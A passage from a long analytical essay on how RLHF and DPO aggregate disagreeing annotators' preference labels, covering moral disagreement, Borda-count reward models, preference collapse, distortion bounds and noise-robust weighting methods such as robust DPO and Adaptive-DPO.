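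Experience can matter in the same way as training. Suppose one reply uses a word that most outsiders consider neutral but that members of a targeted group recognise as a slur. How people use the word and whether its targets find it demeaning are matters of fact, and members of the group usually have better evidence about both. Few outsiders have had the word used against them, so their ignorance has a common cause, and their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Fleisig and colleagues found that annotators' backgrounds help predict their ratings, which is consistent with this but doesn't show whose ratings were correct.

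Members of the group can still misjudge a particular sentence, and they often disagree among themselves. Their knowledge also doesn't settle every related question. If a user asks what the word means, for example, people who agree that it is a slur could disagree about whether the reply should print it.

### Moral disputes

Suppose a user asks whether doctors should be allowed to help terminally ill patients die. Reply A argues that they should and reply B that they shouldn't, and eighty of a hundred annotators prefer A. The annotators may disagree partly about facts, such as how often patients would feel pressured to choose death, and people can be mistaken about those. But annotators who agreed on all the facts might still disagree about what is right. Whether either side would then be mistaken depends on what moral judgements are.

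Moral realists hold that some moral truths are objective, meaning independent of human practices and thinking (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Disagreement*). If there is such a truth about assisted dying, at least one side is wrong, but it could be the majority. A moral error differs from a labelling error because people who hold their view after careful thought wouldn't withdraw the label. To conclude that the minority is probably wrong, a realist would have to show that annotators are competent judges of moral questions and that their errors are largely independent. That is difficult when upbringing and religion shape so many people's views at once.

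The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* describes relativism as the view that moral truth or justification is relative to a culture or society. On that view, annotators from two societies can give opposite labels without either being mistaken. Tersman's *Notes to Moral Disagreement* describes one possible relativist explanation, that the same moral sentence has different truth conditions when different people use it. There would then be no common answer that a vote across both societies could identify.

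Within one society, a relativist can still call a label mistaken if it conflicts with that society's standards. In the crudest version of relativism, those standards are whatever most members accept, so the majority is always right. But this makes every moral reformer wrong until most people agree with them, which is a common reason for rejecting it.

Expressivists hold that moral judgements mainly express attitudes, such as approval and disapproval, rather than describe facts. If they are right, there may be no independent moral fact for the majority to discover. Expressivists can still criticise an attitude for being inconsistent or for resting on false beliefs. Many will also call a moral view mistaken, but in doing so they take a moral position themselves. A developer who accepted expressivism could remove moral dissent from the data, but couldn't describe this as neutral data cleaning.

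Constructivists think that people create moral facts, for instance through a shared social process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such facts would suit a jury theorem, provided society had settled them before the vote. *An Alternative to Relativism* defends divergentism, the view that moral claims can be true or false and deep disagreement is possible, but relativism is false. Of these positions, only the crude form of relativism makes a moral label an error simply because few people gave it.

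### Disagreement between equals

If a question has a correct answer, disagreement can be evidence about what that answer is. Philosophers have mostly studied disagreement between epistemic peers, who are equally likely to judge the question correctly. In an example by David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic calculate each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen argues that each friend should consider the two answers about equally likely.

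This supports the Equal Weight View, which holds that people should give a peer's opinion as much weight as their own. Under this view, they may discount a peer's opinion only for reasons independent of the disagreement. If one friend has drunk too much wine, the other may discount her answer for that reason, but not merely because it differs from his own.

Some adaptive methods seem to break this rule. They reduce a label's weight because a model trained mostly on other people's labels assigns it a low probability, so they discount the annotator for disagreeing. Evidence that the annotator clicked through the task too fast to read the replies would be an independent reason to discount the label.

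Critics of the Equal Weight View think that disagreement can sometimes discredit the person who disagrees. Jennifer Lackey imagines a colleague who denies that 2 + 2 = 4, and argues that she should stop regarding him as a peer on elementary arithmetic. Thomas Kelly argues that one can discount a Holocaust denier's opinion because the evidence that the Holocaust happened is overwhelming. These arguments justify discounting a label that contradicts strong evidence about the subject. But many opposing labels are strong evidence only if the annotators who gave them are competent and don't all rely on the same source.

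Defenders of the Steadfast View hold that it can be rational to keep a belief when a peer disagrees. Some argue this on the grounds that people must trust their own faculties. Developers can't use this argument when they combine other people's labels, because they are outside the dispute and self-trust gives them no reason to favour either side.

The Equal Weight View doesn't support majority voting as developers usually practise it. Under this view, if one peer is 70% confident in a claim and the other is 30% confident, each should move to 50%. Majority voting instead records the winning answer as though nobody had disagreed. The comparison is imperfect, though, because people can suspend judgement, whereas a chatbot has to give the user some reply.

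### Reasons to protect dissent and reasons to discount it

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), defends unpopular opinions for reasons that don't all require the dissenter to be right. A silenced opinion may be true, and anyone who denies this assumes they can't be wrong. Even a false opinion often contains part of the truth. And if nobody challenges a true opinion, most people will hold it as a prejudice, with little understanding of its grounds, until its meaning fades and it stops influencing how they live.

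The possibility that a dissenter is right matters most in cases like those of the pharmacists and the slur. Mill's other reasons apply to a wider range of disputes, including assisted dying, because each side may have noticed something the other missed. But he was defending the freedom to express and discuss opinions, not a right to influence every decision. His arguments support keeping dissenting labels in published data and teaching models to explain the minority's view. They don't show that those labels should have extra weight in training.

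Most people would want to limit the influence of some minorities among annotators. Suppose twenty annotators consistently prefer replies that mock disabled people. They are sincere and would choose the same replies again, so their labels aren't errors by the definition used here. A method that gave more weight to whichever group the model served worst could increase these annotators' influence, just as it would for low-income students.

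The best reason to discount labels that favor mocking disabled people is the harm to others. Mill thought that society may restrict a person's liberty only to prevent harm to other people, and he applied this to speech as well. For example, he thought a newspaper may claim that corn dealers starve the poor, but the law may punish someone who says so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. A preference label is much less dangerous than that speech, but it does more than state an opinion because it helps determine what a model will write to other people. The students who want the grant mentioned need that information, and including it leaves other users with slightly less general advice. But the mockery that other annotators enjoy would harm disabled people.

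The harm done by mockery counts against a preference for it, however many annotators hold that preference. If eighty annotators preferred the mockery and twenty objected, a method that discounts rare labels would weaken the objections.

It is also reasonable to discount dissenting labels that contradict well-established facts or come from annotators who didn't read the replies. Giving dissent extra weight creates an incentive to manufacture it, and if labels are anonymous, a small coordinated campaign may be hard to distinguish from a real minority.

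But the power to exclude harmful preferences can be abused, since majorities have often condemned harmless things as indecent. The political philosopher David Estlund raises a related worry about government by a competent few. He accepts that some citizens may be more competent than others, but argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so the people they excluded could rightly object. Developers who discount a group's labels should likewise be able to state the harm they expect and their evidence for it, and should apply the same standard to the majority's labels.

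### Preferences shaped by deprivation

Even a sincere and harmless label can be a poor guide to what is good for the annotator. Philosophers and economists discuss this problem under the name "adaptive preferences", a term unrelated to adaptive weighting. People form adaptive preferences in response to their circumstances, typically by wanting less when they can't get more.

Jon Elster's example of an adaptive preference is the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster was describing an unconscious process that relieves the discomfort of wanting something unattainable, and that his account doesn't rely on an objective notion of wellbeing. According to Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Elster objected that such preferences aren't autonomous.

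Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum are more concerned with people who learn to expect little because they are deprived. They argue that we should consider what people have reason to value as well as what they say they value. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* applies these ideas to young people who had rejected higher education, a decision similar to the one in the grant example.

Suppose eight of the twenty low-income annotators decided long ago that college wasn't for people like them. They find the grant irrelevant and choose reply A, so the split is now 88 to 12. Their labels are sincere, and they would choose the same way again after rereading the replies. Increasing the weight of the labels for B can't recover a preference that these eight never expressed, and giving more weight to all low-income annotators would also increase the weight of their labels for A. They might choose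 differently if they learned that the grant could make college affordable.

Developers should still be cautious about overriding such labels. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and that they should be distinguished from irrational ones by the person's own appraisal of the preference. Someone who chose an apprenticeship when college seemed out of reach may be glad of that choice even after learning about the grant.

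Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, acknowledges that her list of central human capabilities includes things many women haven't wanted for themselves. She answers the charge of paternalism partly by arguing that governments should make these things possible without requiring anyone to do them. Similarly, a chatbot that mentions the grant leaves the student free to ignore it. Developers could also explain the grant to annotators, ask them to judge the pair again, and record whether they keep their first choice.

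## What happens to a minority when every label counts equally

A developer who gives every label the weight $1/N$ doesn't have to decide whether a dissenting annotator is mistaken. But training still combines everyone's labels into one model, and the loss function determines how. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, review research that treats loss functions as implicit voting rules. They observe that many machine-learning systems already make collective choices this way, often without anyone checking whether the rule is justified.

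With two replies, the one with more labels gets the higher score. The rule is less obvious with three or more replies, and the policy can then turn a modest lead in the labels into near-certainty.

### The voting rule in the loss

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores an option by how often people prefer it to the other options on average. If $p(a,b)$ is the share of annotators who prefer $a$ to $b$, and there are $K$ options, the Borda count of $a$ is

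$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

The paper's own formula also counts each option's comparison with itself as half a win, which doesn't change the ranking. In an election, the same rule gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower.

The theorem assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons between all pairs of options, and a reward model that can give each option any score. Under those conditions, the loss is lowest when the predicted and actual win rates of every option add up to the same total:

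$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

Suppose option $a$ has a higher score than option $c$. The model predicts that $a$ does better than $c$ against every other option, and that $a$ wins more than half of their direct comparisons. So the left side is larger for $a$ than for $c$. Since the two sides are equal, $a$ also has the higher Borda count.

To see how this differs from majority rule, suppose a student asks how to pay for college. One reply explains loans, another scholarships and a third the Pell Grant. The hundred annotators have these preferences:

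- 55 value loans at 2, scholarships at 1 and the grant at 0.
- 25 value scholarships at 2, the grant at 1 and loans at 0.
- 20 value the grant at 10, scholarships at 1 and loans at 0.

| Reply | Preferred to loans | Preferred to scholarships | Preferred to the grant | Borda count | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 110 |
| Scholarships | 45% | – | 80% | 62.5% | 125 |
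| Grant | 45% | 20% | – | 32.5% | 225 |

Loans win under majority rule because a majority prefers them to each alternative. The grant has the highest total value, but the reward model gives the highest score to scholarships, which few people dislike. The fitted scores are about 0.84 for scholarships, 0.63 for loans and 0 for the grant, so the model predicts that 55% of annotators prefer scholarships to loans, when 55% actually prefer loans. One score per reply can't reproduce all three win rates, and fitting the other two better makes this one wrong.

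If the developer removed the grant reply from the data, loans would win by 55 to 45. So a minority's favourite can change which reply wins even when it cannot win itself.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule also rewards dishonesty. If 30 of the 55 people who favour loans falsely claimed to prefer the grant to scholarships, the Borda count of scholarships would fall to 47.5% and loans would win. If all 55 did so, the grant, the option they wanted least, would win with 60%.

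They illustrated the theorem with a simulation in which options were numbered from 0 to 1 and each option's average value equaled its number. Every annotator valued an option below 0.8 at its number. Above 0.8, half the annotators valued an option at twice its number and the other half valued it at zero. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, which ranks an option numbered 0.9 about level with one numbered 0.4. The 0.9 option's average value is more than twice as high, but half the annotators put it near the bottom.

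They also trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. They tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of these prompts. Adding the helpfulness labels raised this to 25.1%. The combined model was not given the instruction each annotator had followed, so it traded one aim off against the other.

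### How an 80% majority becomes a million to one

The original grant example has only two replies, so the Borda count agrees with the majority. The reward model fits the 80-20 split exactly by scoring A higher than B by $\log(0.8/0.2) = \log 4$, or about 1.39. At this stage the model still reflects the minority's preference, since it correctly predicts that 20% of annotators will choose B.

The amplification occurs when the developer trains a policy on those scores. The best policy multiplies each reply's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so

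$$\frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi(B \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)} \times e^{(\log 4)/\beta} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)} \times 4^{1/\beta}$$

If the reference model produces both replies equally often, the odds of A are $4^{1/\beta}$ to one. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove the general version for two replies, that a reply's probability is proportional to its reference probability times $p^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the share of people who prefer it. They report that developers usually set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises $p$ to a power between 10 and 100.

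| Beta | Odds of A, 80-20 split | Share of answers that are B, 80-20 split | Share of answers that are B, 51-49 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 20% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 6% | 48% |
| 0.1 | about 1 million to 1 | 0.0001% | 40% |
| 0.01 | about $10^{60}$ to 1 | effectively 0% | 2% |

The penalty for leaving the reference model is too weak to prevent this. If the policy moves from giving each reply half the time to always giving A, its average score rises by 0.69. The KL divergence also rises by 0.69, but the objective multiplies it by beta, so at a beta of 0.1 the penalty is 0.07, about a tenth of the gain.

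DPO has the same best policy, even though its loss gives more weight to labels that the policy contradicts. Training settles when the margin in favour of A reaches $\log 4$, or about 1.39. At that point each label for B has a weight of 0.8 and each label for A a weight of 0.2, so the twenty labels for B balance the eighty for A. But the margin is beta times the change in the log odds. At a beta of 0.1, the log odds must therefore change by 13.9, which multiplies the odds of A over B by about a million. The extra weight on contradicted labels stops the margin from growing further, but B still almost disappears from the model's answers.

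Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to the KL penalty, because one setting, beta, controls both how close the policy stays to the reference model and how varied its answers are. A developer who lowers beta to let the model learn more from annotators also weakens the pressure for variety. They propose separate settings for the two, which can make the odds of the model's answers match the split in the labels.

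Slocum and colleagues also concede that amplifying the majority can be useful. Annotators in HH-RLHF disagree about 37% of the time, and the paper cites work that attributes much of this to random noise. If everyone prefers A and the twenty labels for B are mistakes, a policy that almost never gives B has corrected them. But the calculation is the same whether the twenty annotators chose B by mistake or because they need the grant.

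The exact odds assume unlimited data and training that reaches the best possible policy. Real training usually stops earlier, so a deployed chatbot is unlikely to give B exactly once in a million answers. But the loss still pushes the chatbot toward those odds for as long as training continues.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the outcome in which a trained model virtually disregards minority preferences. In their first example, 51% of people prefer one of two responses and 49% prefer the other. A correct reward model gives the majority's response a slightly higher score. If the developer maximises that score with no penalty, the best policy gives the majority's response every time.

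That example shows why developers need some penalty, but it doesn't describe standard training. If the reference model is equally likely to give either response and the penalty weight (beta) is 0.1, a 51-49 split among annotators produces a model that gives the minority's preferred response 40% of the time.

They show that for two responses and a beta of 1, standard training multiplies the reference model's odds by the odds in the labels. The trained model therefore matches the annotators only if the reference model produces both responses equally often. Suppose the reference model produces A 99 times as often as B. Labels that favor A 80-20 then give odds of 396 to one, and B appears in about 0.25% of answers, even though the reward model is perfectly accurate.

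A lopsided reference model can also override the majority. If 80% of annotators prefer A but the reference model produces B 99 times as often as A, then at a beta of 1 the trained model still produces B about 25 times as often as A. At a beta of 0.1, the same labels lead it to produce A more than 10,000 times as often as B. Lowering beta therefore gives the majority's preference more weight relative to the reference model.

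Xiao and colleagues tested how strongly reference models favor one response over another by generating two random responses to each prompt with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two small open models. For most prompts, the reference model gave one response a vastly higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect this is partly due to length, because a response's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, so it falls quickly as the response gets longer.

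If length explains these figures, they overstate the loss of minority views. The exact wording of a long reply that mentions the grant is improbable, but the model could mention the grant in thousands of other wordings. To find out whether the view has disappeared, one would have to add up the probability of all these wordings, or sample many answers and count how many mention the grant.

Slocum and colleagues did sample answers, but to measure variety rather than minority preferences. When they asked a DPO-trained model for 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, it often reused the same doctor's name and the same family relationship. On multiple-choice questions, a DPO-trained model was also more overconfident than the model it started from. Both results fit the theory, but neither experiment involved a known group of dissenting annotators.

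### Strength of preference

The calculations so far have counted only how many people prefer each reply. Suppose A is worth 1 more than B to each of the eighty, and B is worth 10 more than A to each of the twenty. Total welfare is higher with B, by 200 to 80, but A still gets four times as many labels.

If B were worth only 2 more to each of the twenty, its total would be 40 and A would be the better choice, but the labels would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that if annotators always choose what they value more, no method that learns only from comparisons can reliably rank options by their average value, even with unlimited data.

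Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the ranking learned from comparisons still matches average value if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every option. Ordinary random variation in taste might meet this condition. The grant example doesn't, because the grant's value is far above average for a few people and slightly below it for everyone else.

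They also show that the Borda count replaces how much an annotator values an option with the share of options that the annotator considers worse. An annotator's top-ranked reply therefore counts the same however much it matters to them.

A developer could ask for numerical ratings instead. Fitting scores to the ratings by minimising the average squared error recovers average value if the ratings are accurate. But one person's 10 may mean less than another's, and anyone who knows the developer averages the ratings has a reason to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be "quite dangerous".

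### How far average welfare can fall

People don't always choose the option they value more, but we can learn something about how much they care from how consistently they choose it. Someone who finds A slightly better may choose B on another day, but someone who needs the grant will choose B almost every time. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use this fact in *Distortion of AI Alignment* to work out how much welfare a training method can lose.

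They scale everyone's values to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that a person prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\kappa\,[u(a)-u(b)]\big)$$

The number $\kappa$ measures how decisively people choose. Gölz and colleagues call it beta, but it is unrelated to the penalty for leaving the reference model. A method's distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value of the policy the method produces, for the population on which it performs worst. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a method with a distortion of 5 can lose four fifths of the achievable value.

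Now suppose that in the grant example, B is worth 1 to each of the twenty, A is worth 0.1 to each of the eighty, and all other values are zero. B's average value is 0.2 and A's is 0.08, so a policy that always gives B achieves 2.5 times the average value of one that always gives A. The table shows how the labels would split and gives two of the paper's bounds for training with no penalty for moving away from the reference model.

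| $\kappa$ | Share of labels for A | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Most that Borda can suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 49.9% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 58% | 5 | 25 |
| 50 | 79% | 25 | 625 |

B gets most of the labels when people choose very inconsistently, even though only twenty people want it. If they choose decisively instead, the split approaches 80-20 and the data contain almost no information about how strong their preferences are.

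The third column is the formula $\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$, which applies when each user gives one comparison and there are many options. Its proof uses a population much like the grant example at a $\kappa$ of 5. A minority values one special option highly, and everyone else values all the other options slightly. The minority's values are ten times as strong but move the probability of choosing a reply only about four times as far from one half, so eighty people with weak preferences cancel out twenty with strong ones. In every comparison, each option is then equally likely to be chosen, so no method can tell which option is special.

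If each user gives several comparisons and the developer can link them to that user, that proof no longer covers every method, because an elaborate method might detect that the same people keep choosing the special option. But Gölz and colleagues show that the bound still holds for standard RLHF, and for any method that gives little probability to an option that loses every head-to-head vote.

Standard RLHF has higher distortion than the best possible method. Without a penalty for moving away from a reference model, it follows the Borda count, and its distortion is at least roughly $\kappa$ when $\kappa$ is large, which is twice the unavoidable minimum. When the policy has to stay near the reference model, the distortion can grow exponentially with $\kappa$. DPO has the same bounds in this analysis.

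The exponential case needs three options. Suppose $\kappa$ is 10 and most people value option $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.1 and $b$ at 0, while two people in 10,000 value only $b$. If annotators almost always compare $a$ and $b$ with $c$ and hardly ever with each other, this minority gives $b$ slightly more wins than $a$, and so a higher score. This matters if the reference model hardly ever produces $c$, because the policy then has to choose between $a$ and $b$. It chooses $b$, although people value $a$ about 500 times as much on average. Equal weighting here favors a minority at the majority's expense. If the developer picks an unrepresentative set of comparisons, equal weighting can harm either group.

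Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback achieves the unavoidable minimum in all these settings. The method looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any other policy within the permitted distance of the reference model. The result concerns average welfare in the worst case and guarantees nothing to a particular minority. If the labels split 80-20 in favor of A and there is no limit on distance from the reference model, Nash learning also gives A every time.

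These are worst cases, and most populations will be less difficult. The third column still matters to anyone who hopes to fix the problem by improving only the loss, because the labels never contained the missing information.

### Experiments with one reward model

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, study what a single reward model does to each group. They prove that its parameters must differ from those that would suit group $u$ by at least

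$$\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

Here $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the data, $\epsilon$ measures how much its preferences differ from other groups', and $D$ is a limit on the size of the numbers the reward model uses to represent a reply. In the grant example, $1-\eta_u$ is 0.8 for the low-income group and 0.2 for everyone else, so the minimum mismatch is four times as large for the minority.

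They then bound the alignment gap, which is how much worse the trained policy performs on a group's own objective than a policy trained for that group alone:

$$\text{gap}_u \ge \frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L} \cdot \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{D^2}$$

$\lambda$ and $L$ are constants that describe the reward model and the policy. The gap grows as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive, and as beta falls. The proof outline uses the square of the mismatch, which seems to give squared terms in $\epsilon$ and $1-\eta_u$, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than the exact expression.

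This bound, which Chakraborty and colleagues call an impossibility result, is positive for the majority as well as the minority, and for two groups of equal size. One reward model can't perfectly suit people who want opposite things, and changing the weights only changes how the mismatch is divided between them. If the labels for B had half the total weight, the factor would be 0.5 for both groups.

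One experiment tested the effect of group size by using GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different preferences and varying the ratio between them. It trained a separate reward model on each mixture and measured how often the model's choices matched each group's.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
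| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

Most of the minority's loss in accuracy occurs by a majority-to-minority ratio of 2:1, when accuracy for the minority is already slightly worse than guessing. Between 1:1 and 10:1, the majority's accuracy rises by only about 5 percentage points, while the minority's falls by 28.

The reported totals are simple averages of the two groups, so each group counts equally. A developer who tested on data with the same 10:1 mixture as the training data would get an overall accuracy of 0.689, almost the same as at 1:1. The developer could not tell from that figure that the model had stopped predicting the minority's choices.

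Chakraborty and colleagues also trained policies on the single reward models for three pairs of simulated groups. GPT-4 then compared the policies' answers with those of Tulu2-7B, the model they were trained from. At a ratio of 10:1, the policies won 54% to 56% of comparisons by the majority's standard, but 45% or 46% by the minority's. Preference training seems to have made the model slightly worse for the minority. But each test had only 50 prompts, so a result of 45% could easily be chance. The tests also shared prompts, which means their results are not independent.

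In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated annotators preferred film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% preferred short ones. The majority didn't care about length, so a short, positive review would have satisfied everyone. The trained model wrote very positive reviews but didn't learn to keep them short. A voting rule alone doesn't explain this, because neither group preferred long reviews. Perhaps longer reviews had more room for praise, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

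The researchers simulated all these annotators and wrote their preferences. Real groups overlap more and are less consistent, so the results show that a single reward model can fail a minority, but not how often this happens to real people. Chakraborty and colleagues' remedy is to train the model for whichever group it serves worst.

### The objection that this is democracy

Someone might reply that nothing has gone wrong, because the answer that eighty people wanted beat the one that twenty wanted, as it would in an election.

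Turning 80% support into nearly 100% of the answers isn't undemocratic in itself. In an election with a single winner, a candidate with 51% of the vote gets the whole office and the other voters get nothing. But the comparison with majority rule holds only when there are two replies. In the example with three, 55% of annotators preferred loans to either alternative, and the reward model still ranked scholarships first.

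Counting every label equally also gives more weight to people who label more. Kirk and colleagues found that a few people can supply much of a dataset's feedback. Suppose each of the eighty annotators in the grant example gives twice as many labels as each of the twenty. The split in the labels is then eight to one instead of four to one, and at a beta of 0.1 the odds against B rise from a million to about a billion to one. To count each person equally, the developer would have to give less weight to each label from the people who labeled more.

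The annotators also differ from an electorate because the company selects them, or collects feedback from whoever its customers happen to be, and the model's answers affect many people who never gave a label. In the grant example, most customers have high incomes. If a school in a poor district adopted the chatbot, most of the students using it might need the grant, but they would get answers chosen by a group in which people like them were a minority.

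Democracies also protect minorities in ways that a training loss doesn't. Courts can strike down a law that violates someone's rights, and a group that loses one election can campaign before the next. Legislators who care strongly about one bill can trade their votes on another for support. The low-income annotators might happily give up any say over the length and formatting of answers to have the model mention the grant, but they have no way to offer that trade.

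The best argument for equal weights is that they apply the same rule to every label, so nobody has to decide whose preferences deserve more. A developer could make that decision badly or in its own interest, and giving intense preferences more weight can favor cruel ones. But even with equal weights, how the minority fares also depends on beta. With the same hundred labels and a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, B makes up a fifth of the answers at a beta of 1 and one in a million at 0.1. Developers normally choose beta to keep the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model, and annotators have no say in the choice.

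## Weights that shrink labels the model finds unlikely

Equal weights count an annotator's mistakes as much as their considered choices. Noise-robust methods try to reduce the influence of mistaken labels without asking annotators to judge again. Some rely on a flip rate that the developer supplies. Others lower the weight of labels to which the model itself assigns a low probability. In the grant example, these are the twenty labels for B.

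### The harm done by real errors

Label errors damage training. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a small language model with DPO on about 20,000 comparisons after reversing some of the labels at random. According to a separate reward model, its answers beat those of a model trained on the original labels 45.9% of the time with 10% of labels reversed, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%.

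Some recorded labels are also hard to defend as a matter of taste. In *RE-PO*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a prompt that asks for the topic of a text as a single number and nothing else. Both responses give the right number, but the recorded winner adds a long series of invented problems and answers, several of them wrong, while the loser adds only a short explanation.

Cao and colleagues also cite an estimate that 20% to 40% of pairs in modern preference datasets may be corrupted or inconsistent. Inconsistent labels can come from people who simply disagree, so the estimate covers disagreement as well as error. A method that removed only real errors would help the low-income students as much as anyone, since they too need correct application deadlines. But how a method treats their twenty labels for B depends on how it identifies errors.

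### Robust DPO and label smoothing

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan introduced robust DPO, often called rDPO, in 2024. The developer supplies an assumed flip rate $\varepsilon$, and the method corrects the loss for it. Write $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ for the ordinary loss on a label with margin $m$. If the label had gone the other way, its loss would be $\ell(-m)$. The corrected loss $\tilde\ell$ should equal, on average over random flips, the loss on the label that the annotator intended:

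$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\tilde\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\tilde\ell(-m) = \ell(m)$$

The same equation must hold with $-m$ in place of $m$. Solving the two together gives

$$\tilde\ell(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, each label has a weight of 1.33 in its recorded direction and −0.33 in the opposite direction. In the grant example, let $m$ be the margin in favour of A. The eighty labels for A and the twenty for B then add up to

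$$80\big[1.33\,\ell(m) - 0.33\,\ell(-m)\big] + 20\big[1.33\,\ell(-m) - 0.33\,\ell(m)\big] = 100\,\ell(m)$$

This is the loss for a hundred annotators who all prefer A. Ordinary DPO stops when the margin reaches $\log 4$, but robust DPO has no labels preferring B left to balance the rest, so it pushes B's share of the answers towards zero for as long as training continues.

How much the method discounts a minority depends on the flip rate $\varepsilon$ that the developer assumes, not on a bias against minorities as such. If a share $d$ of labels dissent, the corrected loss treats the minority's share as $(d-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is the earlier equation for $d$ solved for the size of the minority. With an assumed flip rate of 12.5%, the grant labels would count as 90-10, and with a rate of zero they would stay at 80-20. The correction is right if the assumed rate is right, but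 the developer can't determine that rate from one anonymous label per pair.

A single rate can also be wrong for particular questions. If labels on an easier question split 90-10, an assumed rate of 20% implies a negative minority share, and the loss then falls without limit as the margin grows.

Label smoothing uses the same assumed flip rate but adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it:

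$$\ell_{\text{smooth}}(m) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$$

Label smoothing is meant to keep the model from becoming too confident in any one label. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, the 80-20 split in the grant labels counts as 68-32, so the margin settles at about 0.75 instead of 1.39. At a beta of 0.1, the odds of A are then about 1,900 to one instead of a million to one. B becomes slightly more likely, but only as a side effect, since the same formula would turn unanimous support for A into an 80-20 split.

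Luo and colleagues gave robust DPO and label smoothing the true flip rate, which a developer wouldn't normally know. With 20% of labels reversed, robust DPO raised the win rate from 41.7% to 46.6%, while label smoothing lowered it to 36.6%. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, label smoothing helped in some settings and hurt in others.

### Adaptive-DPO

Robust DPO and label smoothing apply the same correction to every label. Adaptive-DPO gives each label its own weight and recomputes it during training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, developed it for models that generate images from text, where annotators choose between two images for the same prompt. (This is not the team behind *Diverging Preferences*.)

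They call labels that depart from the consensus "minority samples" and name two sources. One is human error, as when an annotator is lazy or misunderstands the task. For example, for the prompt "Dramatic image of the titanic sinking into a glass of water", the recorded winner is an image they consider obviously worse. The other source is "valid but niche preferences", which come from style, culture or personal taste.

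The paper illustrates niche taste with two images of a human girl who used to be a cat. Of 25 people asked to compare them, 18 preferred the left image and seven the right. The dataset records the right image as the winner, so its label agrees with the seven. With such a small sample, the share of people who prefer the right image could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 49%. The paper doesn't report asking anyone twice, so the example doesn't show whether the same people would disagree again.

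Zhang and colleagues call such tastes valid, but they designed the method to suppress both kinds of minority sample. Their stated goal is to identify the label that is "more consistent with general public".

The weights depend on $h$, the margin before multiplication by beta. The method computes $h$ for $M$ copies of the model, namely the current one and averages of its earlier versions. It then calculates

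$$c = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sigma(\rho h_j), \qquad s = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j=1}^{M}(h_j-\bar h)^2$$

Here $\rho$ is a scaling constant and $\bar h$ is the average of $h$ across the copies. The quantity $c$ is close to 1 if the copies contradict the label, and $s$ is high if their predictions differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues call these "intra-annotator confidence" and "inter-annotator stability". The names are misleading, because both formulas compare the model with earlier versions of itself and contain no information about annotators.

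The method multiplies the two and converts the result into a weight:

$$u = c\,s, \qquad w = \frac{1}{1+k\,u}$$

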